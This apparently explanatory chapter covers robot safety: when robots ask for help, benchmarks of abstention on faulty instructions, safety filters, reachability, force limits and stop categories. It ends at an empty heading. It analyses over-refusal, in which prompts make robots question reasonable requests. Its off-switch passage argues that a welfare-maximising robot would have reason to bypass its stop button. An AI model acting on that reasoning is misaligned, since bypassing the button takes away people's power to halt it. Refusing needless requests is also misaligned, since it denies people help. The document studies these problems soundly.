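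They then showed camera images of the failures to six open vision-language models. None diagnosed slips better than a program that always guessed the most common cause. The models' caution also depended on the order of the answer options. Qwen2.5-VL answered that the cause of a slip "cannot be determined" every time when that option came last, but no more than 6% of the time when it came first. It gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 for every slip, while Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

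When the models received the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than the guessing program, answering correctly 46% to 54% of the time. A robot that has dropped a mug may thus be able to learn what went wrong from its gripper's sensors. Pathak and Krishna set the penalty for checking the sensors at half the penalty for a retry. When the penalty for asking a question was 6 or more, checking the sensors was the best choice for four of the six models.

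The models didn't adjust to the penalty for asking a question. The two that Pathak and Krishna studied most closely were right about 32% of the time when they had to name a cause for a slip, so they should have asked until the penalty reached about 5.3. Qwen2.5-VL always asked, whatever the penalty. Cosmos-Reason2 asked between 11% and 89% of the time depending on the wording of the prompt, but the penalty hardly affected how often it asked. Llama 3.2 asked less than a third of the time even when the penalty was low.

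Asking did help. Four models chose the right cause 70% to 81% of the time after a reply, close to the simulated person's 80% reliability. But these replies used much the same words as the list of possible causes. When the replies sounded more like ordinary speech, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%, while the other two models' fell less. One model took "it skidded out" to mean that the object had never been there.

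Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should measure how often a robot is right about each type of failure before it goes into service, and use that figure rather than the model's stated confidence to decide when it should ask. INSIGHT's better results are consistent with this, because it used the model's internal probabilities rather than its stated confidence. One of the six models, Pixtral, showed the same difference when it had the force data. Its internal probabilities were higher for correct answers, but its stated confidence was higher for wrong ones.

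The evidence comes only from small tests, with 35 or 36 failures of each type, on fairly small open models. The strongest current models may diagnose failures better, and real people may give better or worse answers than the simulated person.

### Instructions a robot should question

An instruction can itself be faulty, as when someone asks for "the mug" and there are three, or none. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such faults. Its benchmark, RoboAbstention, has 6,069 instructions for scenes in 1,250 photographs from robot datasets. A robot should *abstain* on all of them, which here means holding off rather than simply carrying out the instruction, for example by refusing or by asking what the person means.

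To build it, Yeke and colleagues had a language model list the objects in each photograph. A program then used fixed rules to find possible problems, such as two objects that fit the same description, and put them into sentence templates. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 97.5% of a sample of 200.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the six main models, but it abstained on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built to plan for robots, abstained on 16.5%. The table shows how often each abstained, by type of problem.

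| Problem with the instruction | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The object isn't there | 75% | 32% |
| Several objects fit the description | 6% | 2% |
| It depends on personal taste | 32% | 60% |
| It doesn't specify the object or place | 20% | 3% |
| It is physically impossible | 26% | 6% |
| It needs a sense or ability the robot lacks | 45% | 20% |
| It contradicts itself | 36% | 17% |
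| It assumes something false, such as that a switched-off screen is on | 29% | 7% |

The six models did worst when several objects fitted the description, the problem that a question would solve most easily. They abstained only 2.6% of the time on average in these cases, and tended to guess which object the person meant. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of the instructions with no extra reasoning and 9.8% with the most. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model with more time to think may work around the problem when it should stop.

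Some of these failures matter less than others. Trying to switch off a screen that is already off probably does no harm, and a wrong guess between two similar blocks is easy to correct. The scoring also counts it as a failure to abstain if the robot plans to check whether a cup is cool before picking it up, although many people would consider that sensible. The rule for asking would therefore allow a robot to act on some of these instructions.

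Changing the prompt made the models abstain far more often. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained 18.2% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 90.8% when it was prompted to abstain from such instructions, and 93.6% when the prompt also included examples. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4% to 88.6% with the same changes. The models could evidently detect most of the problems, but the ordinary prompt was to describe what they would do to complete the task, and they usually did so.

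However, the benchmark contains no reasonable instructions, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The 93.6% therefore doesn't measure how often the new prompt would make the robot refuse a reasonable request. Suppose that 5 in every 100 requests are faulty and the prompt makes the robot question 10% of the good ones. It would catch nearly all five faulty requests but also question nine or ten good ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals and questions would be needless. People might soon learn to ignore them. A fair test would mix faulty and reasonable instructions and report both kinds of error.

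A robot should refuse some instructions even when they are clear. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a set of tools for testing models that control robots, gave six recent models four unsafe instructions. Four of the models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. No clarification would make such a request acceptable, so the robot has no reason to ask about it, and developers may prefer to cover such cases with written safety rules.

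Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which Parada announced in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, tests reasoning models that direct other software. Developers can let such a model use a vision-language-action model or a navigation program as a tool, as Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains. The benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe uses of these tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Testing those predictions should require including some tasks the robot can do, so the benchmark could reveal needless refusals as well as failures to refuse. The announcement gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the newer model still needs a special prompt to question a bad instruction.

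### When too many robots ask at once

So far, each robot has had someone ready to answer its questions. A company with hundreds of robots may have only a few people to help them, so answering one robot makes others wait.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo paused its service in the city that evening.

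Any one of those requests might have been reasonable, since a short wait is worth it to avoid a crash at a junction. The problem was that one event made many cars uncertain at once.

Suppose cars send 50 requests a minute and the staff can answer 20. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait 15 minutes. Even if the power then comes back and requests fall to five a minute, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

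The rule for asking can account for this if the robot knows how long the queue is. In the two-mug example, an answer was worth a wait of nine seconds. If the wait is 15 minutes, the robot should bring the white mug without asking.

When a mistake would be serious, the robot also needs a safe action to take when it has no answer. Suppose the wrong choice would lose 50 points instead of 5. Acting on a 70% guess is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, so the arm should put the mug down and leave the job undone, which is worth 0. Stopping is not a safe default for a car in the middle of a street, because it blocks everyone behind the car, including ambulances. The car's designers have to count that harm as a disadvantage of asking.

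A company can also reduce the number of questions. During a power cut, hundreds of cars need the same information, so one person could confirm the outage for a whole district. Waymo said it would do something similar by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

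Needless requests take up more staff time as a fleet grows. Suppose 100 robots each complete one successful run a minute. At the rates Karli and colleagues measured, the network trained on steps would send about 71 requests a minute during those runs, and the network trained on whole runs about 12. Staff who can answer 20 requests a minute could keep up with the second network but not the first, although the first is better at detecting when a robot needs help.

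A robot also has to choose a good moment to ask. Pathak and Krishna point out that a robot holding something unstable may need to reach a safe position before it asks. If the coffee arm has a question about the route, it should ask before it picks up the mug, or at least before it reaches the laptop, because it may have to hold the mug in place until someone answers.

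## Safety limits beneath learned preferences

Whether a robot infers, asks or defers, it relies partly on its estimate of a person, which can be wrong. Most errors only spoil a delivery, and the person can correct the robot before the next one. But a correction comes too late if the arm swings a full mug into someone's face. Engineers therefore fix some limits in advance and enforce them in a separate layer beneath what the robot has learned.

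A large penalty in the reward function wouldn't work as a safety limit, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose each centimetre of distance from the person is worth 0.08 points and each second costs 0.5, as in the laptop example. Passing 20 cm closer to the person loses 1.6 points, so the robot will do it whenever that saves more than 3.2 seconds. A user who is often in a hurry may also teach the robot to lower the weight on distance. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses a reward that peaks when a humanoid keeps a comfortable distance from people, but treats hard safety boundaries as constraints on training, outside the reward.

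Some researchers learn the safety limits from users too. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) infers safety constraints from people's corrections and proves that a finite number of corrections is enough. The method can also detect when none of its candidate constraints matches what the person wants. It could suit a limit that differs between users, such as how far a mug may tilt. It is a poor way to teach a robot to avoid faces, since someone would have to correct the robot as it approached one.

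### How a safety filter works

A *safety filter* checks each commanded action and changes it if it would break a safety limit. The command can come from a planner, a vision-language-action model or a person with a joystick. In every control cycle, the filter does three things:

1. It takes the commanded action and the latest estimate of where the robot and the people are.
2. It tests whether the action would keep the robot inside a *safe set*, the set of states that the designer allows.
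3. It passes the action on unchanged if so, and otherwise makes the smallest change that keeps the robot inside.

A widely used test relies on a *control barrier function*. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set with a function h, which is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. With a constant gain γ, which is a common choice, a command passes if

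rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

Suppose the mug must stay at least 0.3 m from the person, so h is the distance minus 0.3 m. At a distance of 0.8 m, h is 0.5 m. With a gain of 1 per second, h may shrink by at most 0.5 m per second, which caps the approach speed at 0.5 m/s. The cap falls as the mug gets closer:

| Distance to the person | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m | Approach at up to 0.5 m/s |
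| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | No approach |
| 0.2 m | −0.1 m | Retreat at 0.1 m/s or more |

The last row matters because sensor noise or a sudden movement can put the robot outside the safe set. Ames and colleagues show that enforcing the same condition then brings the robot back into the set.

The mathematics goes back to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set if h never decreases at the boundary. The barrier condition applies everywhere in the set, so the arm slows down as it approaches the 0.3 m line. A filter that enforced only Nagumo's condition would let the arm reach the line at high speed, where it would have to stop instantly. A higher gain makes the arm slow down later and brake harder, so the designer must choose a gain that suits the arm's brakes and load.

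To find the smallest change, the filter looks for the action u that minimises

|u − commanded action|²

while meeting the barrier condition. If the planner commands 0.7 m/s toward the person and 0.2 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the first part to 0.5 m/s and leaves the second alone. For most robots, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every cycle. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a humanoid that a remote operator steers toward electrical switches. Filtering and sending each command took about 5.6 milliseconds on average and 22.2 at most. At 0.5 m/s, a mug moves 11 mm in that longest delay.

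If the robot obeys the barrier condition, it provably never leaves the safe set, but the proof holds only for the robot's model of the world. If the camera places the person 10 cm too far away, the filter will let the mug come within 20 cm of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a filter also needs fresh estimates of the robot's state with justified error bounds, a correction that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

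### Reachability analysis

An action can break no limit now and still make a later failure unavoidable, as Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) point out in *Human-AI Safety*. A heavy mug moving fast just outside the 0.3 m line is still in an allowed position, but no brake may be able to keep it there. *Reachability analysis* identifies such states in advance. For every state x, it calculates

V(x) = the smallest safety margin the robot would ever have, starting from x

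on the assumption that the robot acts as well as it can and everything outside its control does its worst. If V is positive, the robot has some way to stay safe. If V is negative, it may already be too late.

These values give the largest safe set, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines as all the states from which some way of acting keeps the robot out of failure indefinitely. A filter that uses this set can leave every command alone until the robot reaches the edge of the set, then switch to the action that keeps it safe. A hand-written barrier function is usually cruder. It may slow the arm unnecessarily or, if the arm can't brake as hard as the condition requires, allow states from which the arm can't recover.

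The drawback is computation, which grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017). With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, which gives 10²⁸ states without including the person. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. If the problem is small enough, engineers can do the calculation in advance and the robot only has to look up the answer in a table, as in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020). For larger problems, a method called DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate the table, but engineers have to bound the network's errors before relying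 on it.

The designer also has to bound the worst case. If they assume a hand never moves faster than 1 m/s and someone snatches at the mug at 2 m/s, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Limits on force and pressure

A robot that learns from pushes has to let people touch it, so it needs a limit on how hard it may press or hit them, in addition to any minimum distance. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification requires that unintended contact stay below the onset of pain and rules out even slight injuries.

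ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum force and pressure for robot contact with each body region. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits partly to measurements at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the level at which pain began. For an impact shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

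A robot needs to turn a force limit into a speed limit before it hits anyone. The usual model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent soft tissue. When the robot hits at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses move together. By then it has absorbed an energy of

½ × μ × v², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring pressed with force F stores F² / 2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

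v_max = F_max / √(k × μ)

In an invented example, the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, the robot's moving parts have a mass of 4 kg and the hand they hit has a mass of 1 kg. Then μ is 0.8 kg and the maximum speed is 0.75 m/s. If the arm hits a 40 kg torso and nothing else changes, the maximum falls to 0.35 m/s, because the heavier torso is harder to push aside.

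Shape also matters, because force is pressure times area. If the edge of the mug touches a tenth of the area that its side would, the same pressure limit allows only a tenth of the force and a tenth of the speed. A speed that is safe when the arm is holding a sponge may therefore be unsafe when it is holding a fork.

The limits are debatable. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that people began to feel pain below the published limits but could bear more than the limits allow. For each body part, it used the third quartile as the representative value, the level at which three quarters of participants had reached their threshold. Very few people who reached the maximum had even minor bruising, so the limits may protect better against injury than against pain. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out more broadly that any guarantee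 based on such limits depends on the models of contact and injury behind them.

In 2025, ISO moved most of this material into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. The force and pressure limits went into an annex to the second part, and Zanella and colleagues report that ISO kept the core methods behind them unchanged. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that force limiting is now a requirement but the annex with the pain thresholds is informative, meaning it offers guidance. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) explains that only an application can be collaborative, since an arm's safety depends on what it is holding and where it works.

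The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, so it leaves out consumer robots for the home and service robots that deal with the public. The coffee arm could therefore follow it in a factory canteen for staff, but not as a household product. A test on 100 adults is also weak evidence of what would hurt a child's hand. The pain limits cover only mechanical contact, and a bump well below them could still tip hot coffee into someone's lap.

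### Predicting where people will move

The barrier example assumed that the person sits still. If they lean toward the mug at 0.3 m/s, the arm may approach at only 0.2 m/s, because their combined closing speed can't exceed 0.5 m/s. If they lunge at 1 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.5 m/s. The filter therefore needs people's current velocities, and a planner needs a forecast of their motion for the next few seconds.

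Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, make this forecast with the noisily rational model. Their robot assumes that people usually walk straight toward a goal, treats β as its confidence in that assumption, and updates β with every step the person takes. β rises when the person moves as predicted, which narrows the forecast to a thin path, and falls when they don't, which spreads the forecast out so that the robot leaves more room. Bobu and colleagues later used the same idea to detect missing features.

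One surprising step can be enough to change the robot's predictions. Suppose a colleague is walking to a chair, and the robot considers two values of β. Under the high value, the colleague steps straight ahead 99% of the time and to the left or right 0.5% of the time each. Under the low value, all three directions are equally likely. If the robot is 99% sure of the high value, it gives a step to the left a probability of 0.8%. After the colleague steps left, the robot's confidence in the high value drops to 60%, and the probability it gives another step left rises to 14%.

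Fisac and colleagues had their planner reject any position with more than a 1% chance of a collision. In the example, the robot could pass on the left before the surprise but not after it.

They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying through the same space. In one test, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The robot that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. Robots with β fixed at 10 or 0.05 came closer and took longer to reach their goal. When people instead walked to a goal that the robot hadn't considered, all three kept similar distances, but the robot that updated β was several seconds faster. Updating β did no harm when the robot's model was right.

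The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds because, to save time, the planner checks the collision probability at each moment separately. Ten moments at 1% could mean a total risk of anywhere from 1% to about 10%. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the robot keeps replanning as the person moves. The method also assumes that people don't react to the robot, which seems more reasonable for a small drone across the room than for an arm reaching over someone's desk.

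### When a cautious robot freezes

Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could satisfy the safety standards by staying switched off. An overly cautious robot can end up almost as inactive. If it assumed the colleague might walk in any direction at 1 m/s, they could be anywhere within 2 m after two seconds, which covers the whole table. Every route would look dangerous, and the arm would never set off with the coffee. Confidence-aware prediction helps by keeping the forecast narrow until someone's behavior gives the robot a reason to widen it.

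An arm can also freeze when its forecast is perfect. Suppose the person sits directly between the mug and its destination, and the planner keeps commanding the arm straight ahead. At 0.3 m, the filter cuts the forward speed to zero. The command has no sideways part, so the smallest safe change is to stop, and the arm stays there until someone moves. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites several papers on these unwanted resting points. The filter can't solve the problem alone, because going around the person requires a planner that plans further ahead than the next command.

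Sometimes a robot has no room to move away from a person. In an experiment in *Safe-SAGE* (2026), a person crowded a robot toward a wall in a U-shaped corridor until it was trapped, and the safety filter could only settle it in the space that remained. The method gives people a wider margin than objects, so a trapped robot ends up closer to the wall than to the person.

With learned controllers, the filter can also push the robot into situations that its training never covered. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, had a robot arm put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path each time. They trained two vision-language-action models on demonstrations without obstacles. Both models hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in none with one. But with the filter, one of the models, π0.5, closed the drawer in only 5%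 of runs, compared with 45% without it. The filter steered the arm away from the obstacle and into positions from which the model usually could not finish the task.

Huang and colleagues solved this by varying the demonstrations. They used the same number as before but had people complete the task along curved and offset paths, with no obstacle in the way. With the filter on, π0.5 then closed the drawer in 75% of runs. When the demonstrators instead steered around real obstacles in several ways, it succeeded in 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the other model and the other task showed a similar pattern.

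The models still needed the filter after being retrained on these demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, the models avoided a familiar obstacle in 65% to 80% of runs and an unfamiliar one in 35% to 50%. Nobody was in the robot's way in these experiments, and the filter kept only the gripper clear of obstacles, so keeping the robot's forearm from hitting a person would be a harder test.

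### Limits that depend on meaning

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to clear the stove, and it puts a hot pan on a child's chair. The pan moves slowly, touches nobody and stays far from everyone, so a filter based on distance and force would not block the action. The robot can detect the danger only if it recognises that the pan is hot and that a child will sit there.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure this kind of judgement. Its questions ask a model whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. For one part, the Google DeepMind team started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, had a model suggest a hazard such as a chainsaw on the table, and had an image generator add it. A model then wrote several contexts for each picture, because grabbing a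 chainsaw is sensible for a demolition robot and alarming for a butler. Another part turns reports from hospital emergency departments into scenarios, and a third consists of dilemmas. The full collection has about 2.9 million instructions, but the set used for evaluation has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 of its items. (ASIMOV-Agentic is a separate, later benchmark.)

For each dangerous scene, the model also writes a rule that would prevent the harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The software merges thousands of these rules into a *constitution*, a list of principles in plain language. It can then amend each rule by inventing a case in which the rule gives a bad result and rewording the rule to cover that case. Asimov's law against injuring people, for example, would forbid surgery, so the amended version requires minimising harm. To apply a constitution,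 the developers put it at the start of the model's prompt and ask whether an instruction violates it.

Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people's labels 84.3% of the time, averaged across two conditions. One condition used ordinary prompts. The other simulated a model that someone had corrupted, by telling Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution.

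| Rules in the prompt | Ordinary prompt | Swapped values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines on being a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

With an ordinary prompt, the best constitution raised the model's score by only about four points over having no rules, and a two-line constitution did slightly better. This comparison is a little unfair, since the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. The long lists helped mainly when the model's own values were unreliable, because a specific rule leaves less to interpret. The best constitution runs to about 300,000 characters, which is slow for a robot to process and too long for most people to review.

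A constitution is still useful because people can read it, argue about it and change it to suit the place. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might be sensible in a hospital but would severely limit a robot almost anywhere else.

But even good rules don't guarantee that a language model will judge correctly. With an ordinary prompt, the model's judgements under the best constitution still differed from people's in about one case in eight. In a live test, the model judged that a banana shouldn't be cut because a rule protected fragile items. A newer model would probably score higher, but a score only describes the cases in the test. Even if a model matched all 1,140 labels, its failure rate could still be about one in 400, whereas a barrier function covers every state in its model. The judgement also depends on the information the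 language model receives. If someone tells a robot that the bomb on its back is a cake and it can't check, no constitution will help. Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees.

The two kinds of limit can work together. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce limits based on meaning. In the pan example, a model could mark the chair as off limits, and a filter could then keep the pan away from it. The filter would guarantee that the pan stays out of the marked region, but not that the model marked the right region.

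### If a person wants the robot closer or faster

Some people will want the mug at 20 cm, inside the 30 cm limit, and will pull the arm toward themselves to get it. The robot can learn from this that they like the mug close, and then deliver it at exactly 30 cm each time. In a workplace, the decision to move the limit belongs to whoever is responsible for the risk assessment, and a few pulls on the arm shouldn't change it. But a request to move more slowly or stay further away needs nobody's approval, so the robot can comply at once.

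If the robot doesn't explain the limit, the person may keep pulling. Each pull shifts the weight on distance a little further under the update rule for corrections, even though the filter prevents any change in behaviour. After a month, the weight could be extreme. If an engineer then lowers the limit to 15 cm for an unrelated reason, the arm will go straight there, closer than the person ever asked for. Control engineers call a similar problem *windup*. The remedy is to stop updating a weight when the filter, rather than the weight, is holding the robot back.

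A distance limit can also make it harder for people to correct a robot by hand. In the barrier example, an arm 20 cm from a person has to back away. If the filter applies the same limit to hands, the arm will retreat from someone who reaches out to guide it. The designer can avoid this by keeping the mug at least a fixed distance from the head and torso, and relying on force and speed limits for the hands.

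The person may also be asking for something that doesn't require breaking the limit. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) reports signs that people's acceptance of a robot depends more on changes in its speed than on its clearance. Someone who thinks the arm is too hesitant might be satisfied with a smoother approach that still ends at 30 cm. The arm could also put the mug on the table within easy reach.

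### When the filter hides the plan

People react to what the robot does, which may differ from what it planned. Suppose the arm has learned a route that passes 10 cm from the person's shoulder, and the filter moves it out to 30 cm on every delivery. The person is happy with 30 cm and doesn't push the arm. With the numbers from the earlier example of silence, three deliveries without a push raise the probability that the person likes the route from 50% to 93%. If the robot treats that silence as approval of its planned route, it becomes confident that the person likes having hot coffee 10 cm from their shoulder, which they have never experienced.

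The mistake can even reverse the meaning of a correction. Suppose the robot planned a 3-second delivery, but the filter slowed it to a pace that would take 5 seconds because a colleague's hand was in the way. Once the hand is gone, the person pulls the arm along, evidently wanting it to go faster, and the delivery takes 4 seconds. But the update rule compares the corrected motion with the plan, and 4 seconds is slower than 3. With α at 0.2, the weight on time moves from −0.5 to −0.3, as if the person cared less about speed. If the robot compares the correction with the filtered motion instead, the weight correctly moves to −0.7.

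The robot should therefore record both the plan and the filtered motion, but treat people's reactions as evidence only about the filtered motion. Its uncertainty about the plan should not change. Likewise, in the off-switch game, the robot cannot infer from a person's approval of a filtered action whether they would approve the original one.

Filters can act often enough that it matters whether people can tell when they are acting. In the humanoid switching study, the filter changed 8.45% of the operator's commands in one arrangement and 26.78% in another, although the test had the operator deliberately approach the wrong switch. The operator's headset showed whether the system was paused, following commands unchanged or filtering them. A light on the coffee arm could give the person at the table the same information.

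Training a robot with the filter switched on creates a similar problem, because the filter can correct unsafe actions without the controller learning to avoid them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes methods that penalize the controller in proportion to how much the filter changes its actions, so that it learns to propose safe ones itself. The size of these changes is also useful to track after deployment, because a falling rate of takeovers can be ambiguous. *DeMaVLA* recommends that rate as a sign of progress, but it could fall because the robot's plans have improved or only because the filter is correcting bad plans before anyone needs to step in.

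## Stopping a machine that is moving, loaded or balancing

In the off-switch game, switching the robot off is worth 0, whatever the robot is doing. That is reasonable for a program that hasn't started, but a robot's body keeps moving under gravity and momentum after the motors lose power. The coffee arm may be mid-swing, and its gripper may open when the power fails. A robot helping someone out of a chair is holding up part of their weight. A two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance.

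This changes the value of the stop button. In the earlier example, the robot's action was worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, so waiting for the person's decision was worth 8 and acting without waiting was worth 4. Suppose a stop in mid-swing throws hot coffee over the person, which is worth −30. If the person still stops every bad action, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, which is less than the 4 from acting. A robot designed only to maximize the person's welfare would then have reason to bypass the button.

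A robot arm carrying a mug of coffee can spill it by stopping too abruptly. As the mug slows down, the surface of the coffee tilts, and the tangent of the angle is the deceleration divided by gravity. If a mug moving at 0.5 m/s stops within 0.1 seconds, the coffee climbs about 2 cm up the front wall of a mug 8 cm wide. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds, the coffee climbs only half a centimetre, but the mug travels 10 cm before it stops instead of 2.5 cm. How quickly the arm should stop depends on whether a spill or a collision is the greater danger.

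### Kinds of stop

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop, which come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | Power to the motors | What the coffee arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | The brakes clamp the joints and the mug jerks to a halt |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm slows the mug smoothly, then the brakes hold it |
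| 2 | Stays on | The motors slow the mug and hold it in mid-air |

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes a similar distinction. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. An "operational stop" may leave the power on as long as the machine monitors and maintains the standstill.

The category describes how a machine stops, and engineers use other terms for what triggers the stop. A person triggers an *emergency stop*, usually with a red button, and it has to be category 0 or 1. The regulation requires the stop to stay in force until someone deliberately resets it, and resetting it must not by itself restart the machine. A *protective stop* happens automatically, for example when a sensor detects that someone has come too close, and the robot keeps its place in the task so that it can resume later.

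The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards. The stops must act as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". They may also trigger protective movements where necessary, a provision that robots depend on if they have to move to stop safely.

### How much room a stop needs

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption in machine safety, toward a robot that is coming the other way at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. The designer adds a margin of 0.2 m for measurement errors. The distance at which the robot must detect the person is

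person's speed × (reaction + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + ½ × robot's speed × braking time + margin

The factor of ½ appears because a robot that brakes at a constant rate averages half its starting speed while stopping. The terms add up to 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m, most of which comes from the person's walking.

If a slow model takes one second to notice the person, the robot needs 2.24 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.64 m, even with the same brakes. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm. The designer has to use the longest delay that can occur, not the average. If a model usually responds in a fifth of a second but sometimes takes a second, the robot always needs 3.64 m.

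### Control delays and queued motion

A robot that issues commands quickly can still react slowly. In 2025, Figure's first Helix system paired a vision-language model that ran 7 to 9 times a second with a movement network that ran 200 times a second. Its 2026 successor, Helix 02, added the faster balance layer described earlier. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on the first Gemini Robotics model describes a system that issues 50 commands a second but takes about 250 milliseconds to respond to a camera image with new motion. In that time, a mug moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 cm.

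The model keeps the robot moving during this delay by producing a *chunk*, a short queue of future commands. Suppose each chunk lasts half a second, and the person calls out "go round!" just after one begins. If the robot finishes the queue before it replans, the mug moves another 25 cm along the old route. If it replans in the background, it still follows the old commands for the first quarter of a second, or about 13 commands. In 2025, Black, Galliker and Levine proposed real-time chunking, which leaves unchanged the commands that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and makes the rest of the new chunk continue smoothly from them.

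If someone pushes on the arm and holds it still while the queue keeps running, the commanded position moves ahead of the actual one, reaching a gap of 25 cm after half a second. With a spring stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the arm then pulls with 50 newtons, and it will lunge forward when the person lets go. A stop should discard the queue, reset the commanded position to the arm's actual position, and have the robot make a new plan before it resumes.

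The stop also has to work when the model is slow, has crashed or is causing the danger, so engineers keep the path from the sensor or button to the brakes separate from the learned model. The feature that makes Gemini Robotics 1.5 stop for people is part of the model, and Google DeepMind warns that it is not safety-rated. The company compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. A stop that ran through the same model as the robot's other decisions would fail in the same situations as those decisions.

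Some robots do have a safety-rated controller. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, an earlier version of Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, had a safety controller that met *performance level d*, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. That limit is strict for one robot but less so for a large fleet. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would reach a million hours in 100 days, so the limit would allow nearly one dangerous failure in that time. A failure would hurt someone only if the robot needed to stop before anyone had noticed the fault.

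The controller also needs a signal that a person is there. A laser scanner can stop the robot for any object within range, but because it doesn't recognise what the object is, the robot will also stop for pillars and boxes. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Agility's robots, the interviewee explains that a humanoid must first tell a human from a stone pillar, and then power off parts of itself. Recognition makes the robot more useful, but if the recognition software misses a person, even a perfectly reliable controller won't stop for them.

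### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

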